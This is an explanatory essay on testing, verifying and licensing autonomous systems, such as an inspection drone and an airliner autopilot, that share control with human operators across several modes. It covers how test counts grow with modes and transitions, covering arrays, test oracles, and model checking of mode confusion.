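# Testing and certifying autonomous systems that work with people in several modes

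## Interaction modes and the terms of testing

An autonomous system is a machine that can sense its surroundings, choose actions and carry them out with some independence from a human operator. Few such systems work alone all the time. A pilot may steer a drone by hand near a building, watch it follow a planned route on the way back, and on another day let it find its own path. Each is an interaction mode, a defined way of dividing sensing, deciding, acting and authority between a person and a machine. Judging whether the system is safe and useful requires evidence about every mode and about the changes from one mode to another. The US Department of Defense calls producing that evidence test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

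In March 2016 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the department, published *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a paper on TEVV for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its appendix on human-machine teaming covers coactive design, a method for working out how person and machine can support each other in each part of a task. Tate, Grier and colleagues end the appendix by saying that coactive design makes TEVV harder "by increasing the options for human-machine interactions", but that the achievable performance should be much greater than without it.

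The appendix argues for this claim but reports no trial, count of tests or performance score. It supports the first half with some reasoning about how much information the two parties have to exchange, and the second half with an example in which a person and a distant robot work together to recognise objects and pick them up. The person does the recognising, at which people were still more reliable in 2016, and the robot supplies the cameras and the grip. The appendix suggests that together they succeed more often than either would alone, which is plausible.

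Tate and colleagues' claim compares systems designed around mutual support with systems designed without it. They did not claim that extra modes alone improve performance, and a badly designed machine could easily require the extra testing without performing any better.

### From remote control to full autonomy

At one end of the range is remote control, or teleoperation, in which the operator does nearly everything, steering the machine from a distance. In supervisory control, the next mode, the operator gives the machine a task and then monitors it, stepping in only if something goes wrong. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as carrying very high responsibility while giving the operator very little to do.

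In shared control, both parties contribute to the same action at the same time. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a related early system, which the roboticist Terrence Fong built for his doctoral thesis in 2001. Fong's robot drove itself but could ask its operator questions, such as whether the shapes ahead were rocks. If no answer came in time, the robot's software decided and the robot drove on. In full autonomy, at the far end of the range, the machine performs the whole task without intervention.

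Tate and colleagues argue that the rules for collaboration are most complex in the middle of this range, so testing does not get steadily harder as the machine takes on more. Pure remote control and pure autonomy both need little interaction, they say, while continuous joint work needs a rich exchange of information that is harder to validate. This applies only to the interaction. A fully autonomous machine can still be very hard to test for other reasons, such as the variety of surroundings it must handle unaided.

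The name of a mode is a poor guide to how hard the machine's job is. In its framework for unmanned systems, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four modes of operation (remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous) and states that they differ from levels of autonomy. NIST characterises what a system can do by itself by scoring the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people. It gives the example of a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but which nobody considers highly autonomous.

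A mode transition is a change from one interaction mode to another, and a person, the machine or a fixed rule can start it. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) made these transitions central to its plans. Control of a function, or of a whole vehicle, would pass back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances changed. The airman would normally decide when to switch, based on factors such as the risk and whether they could verify what the machine was doing. The machine would take over by itself only in limited cases, such as when time was very short or lives were at stake.

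Autonomy is adaptable when the person changes the mode and adaptive when the machine does. This usage is not standard in the literature. Tate and colleagues use "adaptive" in their title for systems whose response to the same input can change over time, often because they learn. A drone with fixed software can still have adaptive autonomy in the sense used here.

### Levels of automation, and an objection

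The best-known way of ordering these arrangements is by level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described such levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later authors usually reproduce a condensed version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

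Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's chief scientist, used a shorter list in the 2015 report, and Tate and colleagues quote it. It has four kinds of support:

- implementation aiding, where the system carries out what the human has decided, as a flight management computer does;
- situation awareness support, where it combines data from several sources into the picture the operator needs;
- decision aiding, where it lists options and ranks them;
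- supervisory control, where it runs a whole function while the human sets goals and can intervene.

Both lists describe who does what. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected that this leaves out how the parties depend on each other while they do it. At the sixth level in Sheridan and Verplank's fuller table, for example, the computer selects an action and tells the person early enough for the person to stop it. This only works if someone is watching while the computer prepares to act and there is some way to stop it. The table lists each party's functions but includes no stop function, so test cases drawn from it would never include pressing the stop button.

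On this view, the levels also do not form a true scale. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they are, it is not obvious which of the two holds the power, even though finding options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. A machine's degree of autonomy also depends on what "autonomy" means. A machine at level 6, in the middle of the range, may be fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do all of the task work itself, yet have no autonomy in the sense of self-direction, because it acts only on a human's initiative.

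The objection applies more to the condensed list than to the original. Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels to cover "a single elemental decisive step", not a whole mission with several people and machines, and their table had arrows that linked human functions to computer functions. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. Johnson and colleagues were also proposing a rival approach in the same article. A level is still a quick way to state who has authority over one decision, but it is a poor basis for a test plan because many failures of joint work occur in the exchanges that the level leaves out.

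### Coactive design

The rival approach was coactive design. It divides a job into pieces, as traditional task analysis does, but is used to work out how the partners could best do each piece together instead of which partner should do it. In their 2014 article, Johnson and colleagues distinguish two reasons for one party to rely on the other. A dependence is hard, or required, when a party cannot do the job alone. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A dependence is soft, or opportunistic, when the party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a progress report. Their impression, which they present as an observation rather than a finding, is that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependences.

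The method turns this into a table. Designers break the task into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and other capacities each one requires. They then grade every party who might perform or assist with each subtask. If a robot usually recognises a coffee mug, but not always, they mark it as imperfectly reliable. If a person looking through the robot's camera could catch the errors, they mark that person as a possible supporter. Together, the two marks indicate a relationship that the designers may decide to build.

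Whatever relationships they choose, the design has to meet three conditions.

*Observability* means that each party lets the other see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the environment. It also covers the ability to notice and interpret such signals.

*Predictability* means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.

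*Directability* means that each party can influence what the other does. Commands, suggestions and well-timed warnings all count.

All three conditions apply in both directions between the machine and the operator. A machine that displays its own status perfectly but takes no account of what the operator is doing meets only half of the first condition. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so Johnson and colleagues tell designers to aim for what is sufficient to support the chosen relationships. They offer results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest, as evidence that the method works.

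Their account also explains, almost in passing, why testing gets harder, and does so better than the IDA appendix. A blind person who cannot navigate alone can rely on a guide dog, but then has to control where the dog goes. Remedies create new dependences, which may call for further remedies. In a machine, each remedy is another behaviour to specify and test, and many of these behaviours would not exist in a simpler design.

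### An inspection drone

A hypothetical drone with ordinary parts can illustrate these ideas. It photographs bridges and towers for cracks, with one pilot on the ground. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues noted in an earlier paper, also titled *Coactive Design*, that drone developers first worked on stable flight and following waypoints (positions on a planned route), then on how much to let the aircraft do without direction, and only afterwards on teamwork with operators. The example drone has modes from each of these stages.

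| Mode | The pilot | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Steers and takes the photographs | Stays level and follows the stick |
| Supervised waypoint flight | Approves a route, watches, can pause it | Flies from point to point along the route |
| Shared control | Steers and takes the photographs | Detects obstacles and stops or swerves before reaching them |
| Autonomous inspection | Names the structure and receives reports | Plans the path, avoids obstacles, chooses the photographs |

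The pilot may switch from any mode to any other at any time. The drone may start one transition itself. If its cameras lose sight of the structure during autonomous inspection, it hovers and changes to shared control, which leaves the pilot to steer. A fixed rule also switches the drone from any mode to supervised waypoint flight along a stored route home when the battery falls to its reserve, and the pilot can cancel that switch. The drone is therefore mostly adaptable and slightly adaptive.

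The same push on the stick has different effects in different modes. If a pilot pushes towards a tower, the drone will stop short of it in shared control but hit it in manual control. A pilot who wrongly believes that shared control is on has mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in or what it will do in that mode. A clear display of the current mode helps (observability), but the pilot also needs to know how close the drone will come before it stops (predictability) and needs a way to make it go closer when the job requires it (directability).

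### Verification, validation and permission to fly

Suppose the specification requires the drone, in shared control, to stop two metres from any obstacle. Engineers fly it at walls, wires and branches, and it always stops at two metres. They have verified that the system meets its specification. But suppose the cracks it is meant to find only show up in photographs taken from one metre. The drone then fails validation, which tests whether a system serves its intended use. Pilots would probably avoid the limit by switching to manual control, where nothing protects the drone.

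Tate and colleagues make the same distinction between performing as designed and performing as needed. In their example, a driverless car can obey every traffic law and still wait too long at a stop sign or brake in a way that makes its passengers uncomfortable. To judge such behaviour, a tester needs a test oracle, a rule or a judge that determines whether what the system did was acceptable. The IDA paper calls this a normative oracle. Oracles are easy to write for circuit voltages and for collisions. They are difficult to write for behaviour between these extremes, such as good driving or good cooperation, which may depend on the judgement of experts.

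Testers also have to choose which situations to try, because the drone's state space is far too large to test in full. A system's state space is the set of all situations it can be in, including its inputs, memory, mode and surroundings. Testers can sample it by following the operational profile, which is how often each mode, task and condition occurs in real use. They can also build a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any two factors (or three, or more) appears at least once. The pilot is part of the situation too. Where human pilots are too slow or too expensive for the number of tests, testers can use a simulated user, a program that plays the person, though it may not make the same mistakes as people.

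Certification is an authority's finding that a design meets stated requirements. Licensure is permission to operate under stated conditions, and the authority can widen or withdraw that permission as evidence accumulates. In the main volume of the IDA paper, Tate and colleagues use "certify" more narrowly, for establishing single claims about a system, such as that it can detect buildings in flight. A licence then rests on many such claims. They compare it to a driving licence, which does not prove that its holder will never crash and does not permit them to drive a bus. A licence for an autonomous system would specify the missions, the environments and the concept of operations (the plan for who does what, when and with what authority). They thought it unlikely that all of a system's modes would be licensed at the same time.

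## How the number of tests grows with the number of modes

The pilot of the inspection drone can switch from any of its four modes to any of the other three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 transitions. A change from manual control to autonomous inspection counts separately from the change back, because software has to take over a moving aircraft in the first case and a person does in the second. In general, M modes have M(M − 1) transitions. If the manufacturer adds a fifth mode, in which the drone inspects a tower by itself but asks the pilot about any mark it cannot classify, the number of transitions rises from 12 to 20.

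The outcome of a transition may also depend on what happened earlier. If the drone still has a route in memory from a previous flight, a later switch to supervised waypoint flight could send it along the old route. Testers can only catch such a fault by flying sequences of modes. A sequence with three changes can start in any of the M modes, and each change has M − 1 possible destinations, so there are M(M − 1)³ sequences, which is 108 for four modes and 320 for five. With ten changes, which a busy day could include, there are 236,196 and 5,242,880. The count grows as a power of the number of modes but exponentially with the number of changes, so what a system retains from one mode to the next can affect the number of tests more than how many modes it has.

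The same transition can also have different causes. The pilot can start all 12. The drone can start one, from autonomous inspection to shared control, and the low-battery rule can start the three that lead to supervised waypoint flight. That makes 16 cases, which are worth separating because a pilot may miss a change that they did not start. If each case can occur while the drone is hovering, cruising or braking for an obstacle, there are 48. Four wind strengths and three levels of light bring the total to 576, or 900 with the fifth mode.

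Engineers call this multiplication state-space explosion. In a later IDA paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that autonomous systems have so many possible situations that testers could never try even a representative sample.

### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

One successful flight in each situation would be weak evidence, because a drone that fails once in 100 attempts at a transition will nearly always pass a single attempt. If every trial either succeeds or fails, the trials are independent, and each has the same probability of failure, p, then the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can use this formula to work out how many attempts are enough.

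Testers who want to claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p need a run of successes so long that a system failing with probability p would produce it with a probability of at most 1 − C. This means that (1 − p)ⁿ must be no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the smallest sufficient number of trials, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

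To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, testers need ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up to 2,995 trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, 3/p is a good approximation, where p is the upper limit on the failure probability. If the plan allows one failure, testers need about 4,700 trials.

Suppose that every mode and every transition needs its own demonstration. M modes have M(M − 1) transitions between them, which makes M² items to test. Four modes need 16 × 2,995 = 47,920 trials and five need 25 × 2,995 = 74,875. At ten trials a day, the four-mode drone would take about 13 years to test and the five-mode drone more than 20.

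Even this is slightly too lenient on the manufacturer. Each demonstration allows a 5% chance that an item at the limit will pass, so 16 demonstrations allow 16 such chances. Testers can keep the overall chance of any false pass at 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of items. Each item then needs 5,766 trials with four modes and 6,212 with five, for totals of 92,256 and 155,300.

One failure in 1,000 is also a modest standard for anything that could kill someone. Sparrow and colleagues mention explosives and similar materials, which the military fields only after analysis has put the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Under the formula, demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Sparrow and colleagues consider that much testing infeasible. They point out that safety engineers already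 have another approach, building an argument for dependability from all the available evidence.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials much cheaper. Tate and colleagues describe methods that count each simulated run as a success or a failure in this way. Measuring rare failures still takes many runs, although testers can reduce the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. But the failure rate of a simulated drone with a simulated pilot describes only the simulation, so someone has to show that the real pair behaves similarly.

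### Pooling evidence across modes

The M² total rests on the assumption that a success in one mode is no evidence about any other. Testers can instead run whole missions. If they draw the missions at random from the operational profile, 2,995 missions without a failure support the claim that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 fails, however many modes the system has.

However, the claim is only about the average mission. Suppose pilots use manual control in 1% of missions. A sample of 2,995 missions will include about 30 with manual control, and 30 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that manual control fails less than about 9.5% of the time. Testers would need about 299,500 missions for manual control to come up 2,995 times. The rare mode may well matter most, since a pilot is likely to take manual control when something else has gone wrong.

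Testers could instead order 2,995 extra flights in manual control. This is far cheaper than waiting, but it changes what they are measuring. A pilot who takes off in manual control on a calm morning, knowing it is a test, is in a different position from one who grabs the stick in a gust because the cameras have failed. For the results to apply to real use, the extra flights have to reproduce the conditions in which people use the mode.

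Pooling also needs a stable profile. Suppose manual control fails in 5% of the missions that use it, and the other missions fail once in 10,000. With manual control in 1% of missions, the overall rate is about 0.6 failures per 1,000 missions, which meets the standard. If pilots come to like manual control and use it in 5% of missions, the rate rises to about 2.6 per 1,000 and the claim becomes false, even though the drone has not changed. People often change how they use a system as they gain experience with it.

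Test results also hold only if the machine stays the same. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, list changes after fielding among ten recurring challenges for testers. They say that a system that keeps learning in service needs periodic retesting, and that testers need some way to predict how its learning might change its behaviour or the team's. Even after an ordinary software update, testers have to decide how many of the 2,995 earlier missions still count.

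Sparrow and colleagues reject statistical sampling as a solution to state-space explosion because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an adversary. This objection is strong before a system enters service, when any operational profile is a guess about how people will behave with a machine they have not yet used. It is weaker afterwards, since an operator with 500 drones in the field can sample the distribution by selecting missions at random, without having to specify it. In war the objection is strong again, because an enemy who finds a condition that the system handles badly will make that condition common.

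### Covering arrays

A tester may care more about whether some combination of conditions breaks the system than about its failure rate. Finding such combinations can take surprisingly few tests.

Tests of the drone could vary ten factors with four values each: its current mode, its previous mode, the mode the pilot believes it is in, the pilot's other work, the wind, the light, the type of structure, the distance to it, the battery charge and the radio signal. These have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. But the testers may only want every pair of values from different factors, such as strong wind and a low battery, to occur together in at least one test. A covering array can do this with far fewer tests, because each test covers 45 such pairs at once, one for each pair of factors.

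Any two factors have 16 combinations of values and each test covers only one of them, so pairwise coverage needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen are enough for up to five factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact minimum as 19 for six factors and 21 for seven. Adding factors cannot lower the minimum, and Colbourn's (2010) tables of the best known sizes list 24 tests for ten factors, so the true minimum for ten is between 21 and 24. NIST notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown except for pairwise coverage of two-valued factors.

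Covering larger groups of factors costs more:

| Factors covered together | Simple minimum | Best known size (Colbourn) | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 64 | 112 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 256 | 508 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,044 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 11,197 | 1.1% |

Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that the number of tests for a given group size grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. Going from five factors to ten raises the best known pairwise size from 16 to 24, while the number of full combinations rises from 1,024 to more than a million. An extra mode adds more tests than an extra factor. With a fifth mode, the three factors that refer to modes have five values each, so the pairwise minimum rises from 16 to 25, which is again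 M². The number of full combinations nearly doubles, to 2,048,000.

Engineers who use a ready-made array may not get the smallest one known. NIST offers a large library of them, but Grömping, who has surveyed the available catalogues, warns that some are substantially larger than the smallest known. Colbourn's tables list the smallest known sizes, with brief notes on how to construct the arrays, but don't include the arrays themselves.

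Pairwise coverage is weaker for modes than it looks, because a transition already involves two factors, the previous mode and the current one. An array of 24 tests can include every transition but still omit the change from autonomous inspection to shared control in poor light, which involves three factors. Adding a weak radio signal makes it four. For a system with many mode changes, the 112 or 508 tests in the middle of the table are a more sensible starting point.

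The arrays also work best for faults that appear every time their conditions occur. If a fault shows up in only 10% of flights with the combination that triggers it, a single flight will probably miss it. By the formula above, testers need 29 such flights to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating a three-way array 29 times takes 3,248 flights, which is more than the 2,995 needed to support a claim about the overall failure rate.

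### Do faults really involve few factors?

Testers who cover only combinations of two or three factors assume that few faults depend on more. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, among others, studied software failures and concluded that most were caused by interactions between a small number of parameter values. This is partly because programmers write conditions such as "if the battery is low and the signal is lost", and a fault in that branch appears whenever both are true, regardless of the other factors. NIST (2016), in a presentation on experimental design for software, gives an example with ten effects that can each be on or off. There are 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests can cover every combination of settings for any three effects.

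It is much less clear that the finding carries over to learned components. A neural network that detects cracks has no branch for "low light and wet concrete". Its output depends on thousands of pixels together, and small changes across many of them could add up to an error without any two or three being responsible. Sparrow and colleagues similarly consider the state space of autonomous systems in general too complex and nonlinear for traditional experimental designs to guarantee adequate coverage.

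Lanus and colleagues note that testers using covering arrays must know the relevant factors and divide continuous ones into separate values. Before counting tests, testers must decide, for example, whether light matters and how many levels of it are enough. If the network fails when the sun is low and directly behind a lattice tower, an array with only "bright" and "dim" as its values for light could miss the failure however many factors it combines.

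People fit the scheme even less well, because a tester can set the wind speed in a simulator but cannot set how overconfident a pilot becomes after a few easy flights. The pilot also changes during the test, because flying each combination is partly practice for the next. Lanus and colleagues recommend designs from psychology that compare different people with each other and the same people under different conditions, so that testers can separate the human contribution to the result. These designs help testers account for variation between pilots but provide no evidence that failures of joint work involve only two or three factors.

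Covering arrays are therefore good for finding faults in the conventional software around a learned component or a person, including the code that switches modes. For the learned component or the person, they are a decent way to spread tests out. Testers can also choose each new test based on earlier results. Lanus and colleagues describe methods that divide the effort between conditions where the outcome is most uncertain and conditions that already look promising, and Sparrow and colleagues consider efficient search for problem areas one key to handling state-space explosion. However, testers cannot use the success rate from such a search in the zero-failure formula, because they deliberately looked for failures.

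### What a human partner adds

Sparrow and colleagues claim that the state space grows even faster when people and machines share responsibility for perceiving, reasoning and choosing actions. They expect real-time interaction to add "orders of magnitude" to the complexity of ensuring safe performance, because safety then also depends on timing and psychology. They offer no calculation to support this.

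The drone can be in any of four modes, and the pilot can believe it is in any of the four. That makes 16 combinations, and 12 of them are cases of mode confusion, where the pilot is wrong about the mode. With five modes there are 25 combinations, and the pilot is wrong in 20. Testing the drone alone covers at most four of the 16, or five of the 25. The pilot may also be watching the drone or looking elsewhere, which doubles the total, and may react after half a second or after five seconds. The drone may also have its own estimate of what the pilot wants, which can be wrong.

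Some of these combinations can fail even when neither the person nor the machine makes a mistake. Sparrow and colleagues describe a case in which several plans would work, but the mission fails because the person follows one and the machine another. If a gust hits the drone near a tower, for example, the pilot might climb over the tower while the software steers around it. The pilot's judgement and the drone's obstacle avoidance would both pass if tested separately.

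Faults also become harder to diagnose, not just to detect. In another of their examples, a radar system should alert its operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing one type. The radar may not detect it, the software may misclassify it, withhold the alert as inappropriate or present the alert badly, or the operator may not notice the alert. Testers cannot choose a repair until they know the cause, and every repair requires more tests. This is why Sparrow and colleagues want instruments that record what both the human and the machine perceive and decide, and why they treat the concept of operations as part of the design. If that plan changes late in development, much of the earlier evidence about the team no longer applies.

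The argument is convincing about the number of possible states, but it does not show that every one needs a test. A person rules out some states, since a competent pilot will not launch in a storm or send the drone into a crowd. A fully autonomous drone has to handle those cases by itself, and its testers have to check that it does. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that training and common sense currently prevent many failures, and that testers of autonomous machines will need explicit evidence that the machines avoid them.

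### Is the middle of the range the hardest?

A simple model supports Tate and colleagues' view that the rules for collaboration are most complex midway between remote control and full autonomy. In the model, a job has ten subtasks, each of which depends on all the others. If the machine does j of them and the person does the rest, j(10 − j) pairs of subtasks are split between the two, and each split pair may require them to exchange information. The number of split pairs is zero when either party does everything and peaks at 25 when each does five subtasks.

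The model assumes that every link between subtasks is equally demanding, but in real designs some links demand more than others. The drone's shared control mode is in the middle of the range but needs very few rules, because the pilot steers and the drone stops before obstacles. Supervised waypoint flight leaves more of the flying to the drone but has a longer protocol, because the pilot has to receive a route, approve it, watch the drone's progress and be able to pause the flight.

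The ends of the range are also less simple than they appear. In remote control, the pilot depends on the drone for everything they see, so the drone sends a lot of information, even if the rules for exchanging it hardly vary. Tate and colleagues support a claim about the complexity of protocols with a remark about the richness of the information, but a simple protocol can carry rich information. At the autonomous end, the drone hands control to the pilot when it loses sight of the structure. This handover is rare but difficult to test. Sparrow and colleagues add that even a fully autonomous car has a safety driver during testing, and someone has to design that role too.

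The claim is a fair rule of thumb for systems whose partners actually exchange information throughout the task, but it does not locate the peak for any particular system. For a system like the drone, which offers several positions along the range, the number of positions and the ways of moving between them may matter more than which position is hardest.

### Designs that need fewer tests

The number of tests does not always grow steeply. Sparrow and colleagues cite anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking as autonomous functions that pose no new problems for testers. An anti-lock system compares a well-understood sensor reading with a threshold to determine whether to pump the brakes. It has few inputs, so its state space stays small. Testing becomes difficult when designers combine many sensors and let the software control steering, acceleration and braking together.

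Designers can also keep the number of transitions down. The simplest case is a set of independent modes, where each mode behaves the same way however the drone entered it. Testers then need to examine each mode and each way of entering one, which makes 2M items instead of M², and longer histories add no further items. To make the modes independent, designers have to clear old routes, targets and settings at every change.

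Another design forbids some transitions. If the modes form a line and the pilot can only move to a neighbouring one, there are 2(M − 1) transitions. A third design sends every change through a common safe state, such as a hover in which the drone holds its position and waits. Each mode then needs one transition into the hover and one out. The M modes, the 2M transitions and the hover itself make 3M + 1 items.

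| Design | Trials with four modes | Trials with five modes |
|---|---|---|
| Any mode to any other | 47,920 | 74,875 |
| Every change through a hover | 38,935 | 47,920 |
| Neighbouring modes only | 29,950 | 38,935 |
| Independent modes | 23,960 | 29,950 |
| One stable profile, overall rate only | 2,995 | 2,995 |

These totals are based on 2,995 trials per item. Adding a fifth mode requires 8,985 more trials with the hover, or 26,955 more when every mode connects to every other. Testing five modes with a hover takes no more trials than testing four without one.

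Testers may be able to reduce the number of tests further by examining the machine's internal structure. If all 12 of the pilot's switches run through the same piece of software, evidence about one is partly evidence about the rest. Lanus and colleagues describe hierarchical testing, in which engineers test components first, then subsystems, and then the whole system. When the parts interact only through a narrow and well-defined connection, the numbers of tests for each part roughly add instead of multiplying. Tate and colleagues also expect reasoning from parts to wholes to be indispensable for complex systems, and suggest making software components take turns so that their behaviour is easier to predict. This approach is poorly suited to a pilot and a drone flying together in shared control, because the purpose of that mode is for them to adjust to each other continuously.

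Every restriction on switching modes also limits what the user can do. A pilot who has to pass through a hover loses a second or two, which is harmless beside a bridge on a calm day but could destroy the drone in a strong gust. If only switches between neighbouring modes are allowed, a pilot who needs manual control immediately might have to go through another mode first. Some machines also have no equivalent of hovering. For example, a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop and wait for instructions.

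A safe state can still be useful as a last resort, even if normal changes do not pass through it. Tate and colleagues discuss monitors that watch a running system and switch it to a safer alternative when it approaches a limit. Much of the safety case could then rest on a small monitor and a simple fallback instead of on software too complex to test fully. However, the monitor can switch too late or when it should not, and Tate and colleagues conclude that engineers must verify the monitoring and switching logic by other means.

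## Specifying correct collaboration and proving it in models

Someone has to decide whether each trial in the counts above was a success or a failure. This is hard when the pilot and the drone finish the job awkwardly, or finish it well but in a way the tester did not expect.

Suppose the pilot has to photograph a bolted joint in shared control, and a cable hangs in front of it. The pilot can fly over the cable, under it, or round from the other side of the tower. All three routes are fine. A tester who records one good flight and compares every later flight with the recording will fail flights that take the other two routes. The comparison can also pass a bad flight, since a drone can follow the right path while its pilot steers against the obstacle avoidance throughout.

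Tate and colleagues treat this as a drawback of coactive design. When a machine only follows orders, a tester can check whether it carried them out. Joint work needs a test oracle that accepts several ways of doing the same mission, and Tate and colleagues do not settle how to write one.

### Three tiers of oracle

Tate and colleagues sort oracles into three tiers by the level of behaviour they apply to. The bottom tier, for components, and the top tier, for the mission, are the easy ones, because component oracles follow from the engineers' design and mission oracles follow from what the customer asked for, such as usable photographs.

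The middle tier covers behaviour such as how long the drone waits before it hands over control, or how often it overrules the pilot without good reason. The customer's requirements do not mention these things, because they only arise in some designs. The design specification cannot serve as the standard either, because the question is whether the behaviour it specifies is good. Tate and colleagues add that no local instrument can measure such behaviour, and that there will be enough of these oracles to make automatic scoring useful and perhaps necessary. Most development programmes at the time neither specified nor measured behaviour at this level, but Tate and colleagues expected this tier to provide the most useful evidence for a licence. That seems right for a human-machine team, because observability, predictability and directability belong almost entirely to this tier.

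Some of the proposed oracles would examine the machine's internal state. For example, the numerical weights in a learning system should settle over time. If they keep swinging back and forth, that counts against the system, even if all its choices so far have been reasonable. Testers could do something similar for a team by comparing the drone's estimate of what the pilot wanted with the pilot's own account after the flight.

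### Rules in place of a script

A tester can accept several solutions by dropping the script and writing rules that every acceptable flight obeys. For the drone's shared control mode, they might include these:

- The drone never enters or leaves shared control by itself until it has signalled the change and the pilot has acknowledged the signal.
- Whenever the drone stops or swerves against the pilot's command, it displays the reason within half a second.
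- When the pilot selects manual control, the drone stops overriding the stick within a fifth of a second.

Each of the three ways around the cable can satisfy these rules, and a program can check a flight recording against the rules without an expert.

Writing down the first rule exposes a problem. If the radio link has failed when the low-battery rule is due to send the drone home, the acknowledgement never comes, and the drone waits until its battery is empty. The designers need an exception, perhaps that the drone changes mode after ten seconds without an answer. But then the rule no longer guarantees that the pilot knows which mode the drone is in.

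A drone that never takes off also obeys all three rules, because they are safety properties, which require only that something bad never happens. The tester also needs liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, a pilot who keeps steering towards a reachable point should eventually get there. A drone with twenty minutes of battery has to get there within a time limit, and choosing that limit is again a judgement about good cooperation, so rules reduce the work left to expert judges but don't remove it.

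### Searching every state of a model

A tester can check such rules on actual flights, while model checking applies them to every sequence of events that a model allows. Engineers describe the machine as a finite set of states and the events that move it between them. A program tries every possible event from the initial state, then does the same from each new state it reaches until it finds no more. If a state breaks a rule, the program prints the sequence of events that led to it, called a counterexample.

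*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a simple case in which Campos and Harrison modelled a hospital pump that delivers medicine into a vein. They checked whether the top line of the pump's screen shows one of three messages if, and only if, the pump is delivering medicine. The check failed because a nurse could press a function key during delivery and replace the message with something else, so the screen would no longer show that the pump was running.

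A fault like this might confuse someone, but the model contains no one to be confused. Analysts can add a second state machine for what the operator believes the device is doing, and run both machines on the same events. They also have to define when the two agree. Let m be the machine's state and b the operator's belief, and let A(m, b) mean that the belief is adequate for that state. The property to check is then:

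A(m, b) is true in every reachable combination of m and b

Mode confusion is any reachable combination for which A is false. A pilot can fly well without knowing most of what the software does, so A should cover only what the pilot needs to know to choose the next action.

### The altitude capture on the MD-88

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

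The MD-88's autopilot has several pitch modes, which control how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a set rate, in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in ALT HLD it stays at its current altitude. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which ends the climb at an altitude set on a dial. Without capture, the aircraft keeps climbing. Close to the chosen altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. At the same moment it disarms capture, because ALT CAP is now controlling the level-off.

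One crew was climbing from 2,100 feet to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed. At about 4,000 feet the captain selected IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot changed to ALT CAP, and a tenth of a second after that the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. Before the mode change, turning the wheel would only have changed the rate of climb. After it, turning the wheel took the autopilot out of ALT CAP with capture already disarmed, so nothing limited the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet, and the captain said "Oops, it didn't arm". It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he pressed the altitude hold button.

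Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. A third variable represents the pilot's belief about whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. The pilot believes that capture stays on from when the pilot arms it until the aircraft arrives, unless the pilot turns it off. This belief does not include ALT CAP. The pilot may well know that ALT CAP exists, but can reasonably think of it as how the autopilot carries out the capture.

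Six events can occur. The pilot can select any of the three ordinary pitch modes or press the capture button, and the aircraft can come near the chosen altitude or arrive at it. The belief is adequate when:

believed capture = (capture is armed, or the pitch mode is ALT CAP)

The search found a mismatch in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. In this sequence, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot selects VERT SPD. The pilot still expects the aircraft to level off at that altitude, but it will not. The simulator incident followed the same essential steps.

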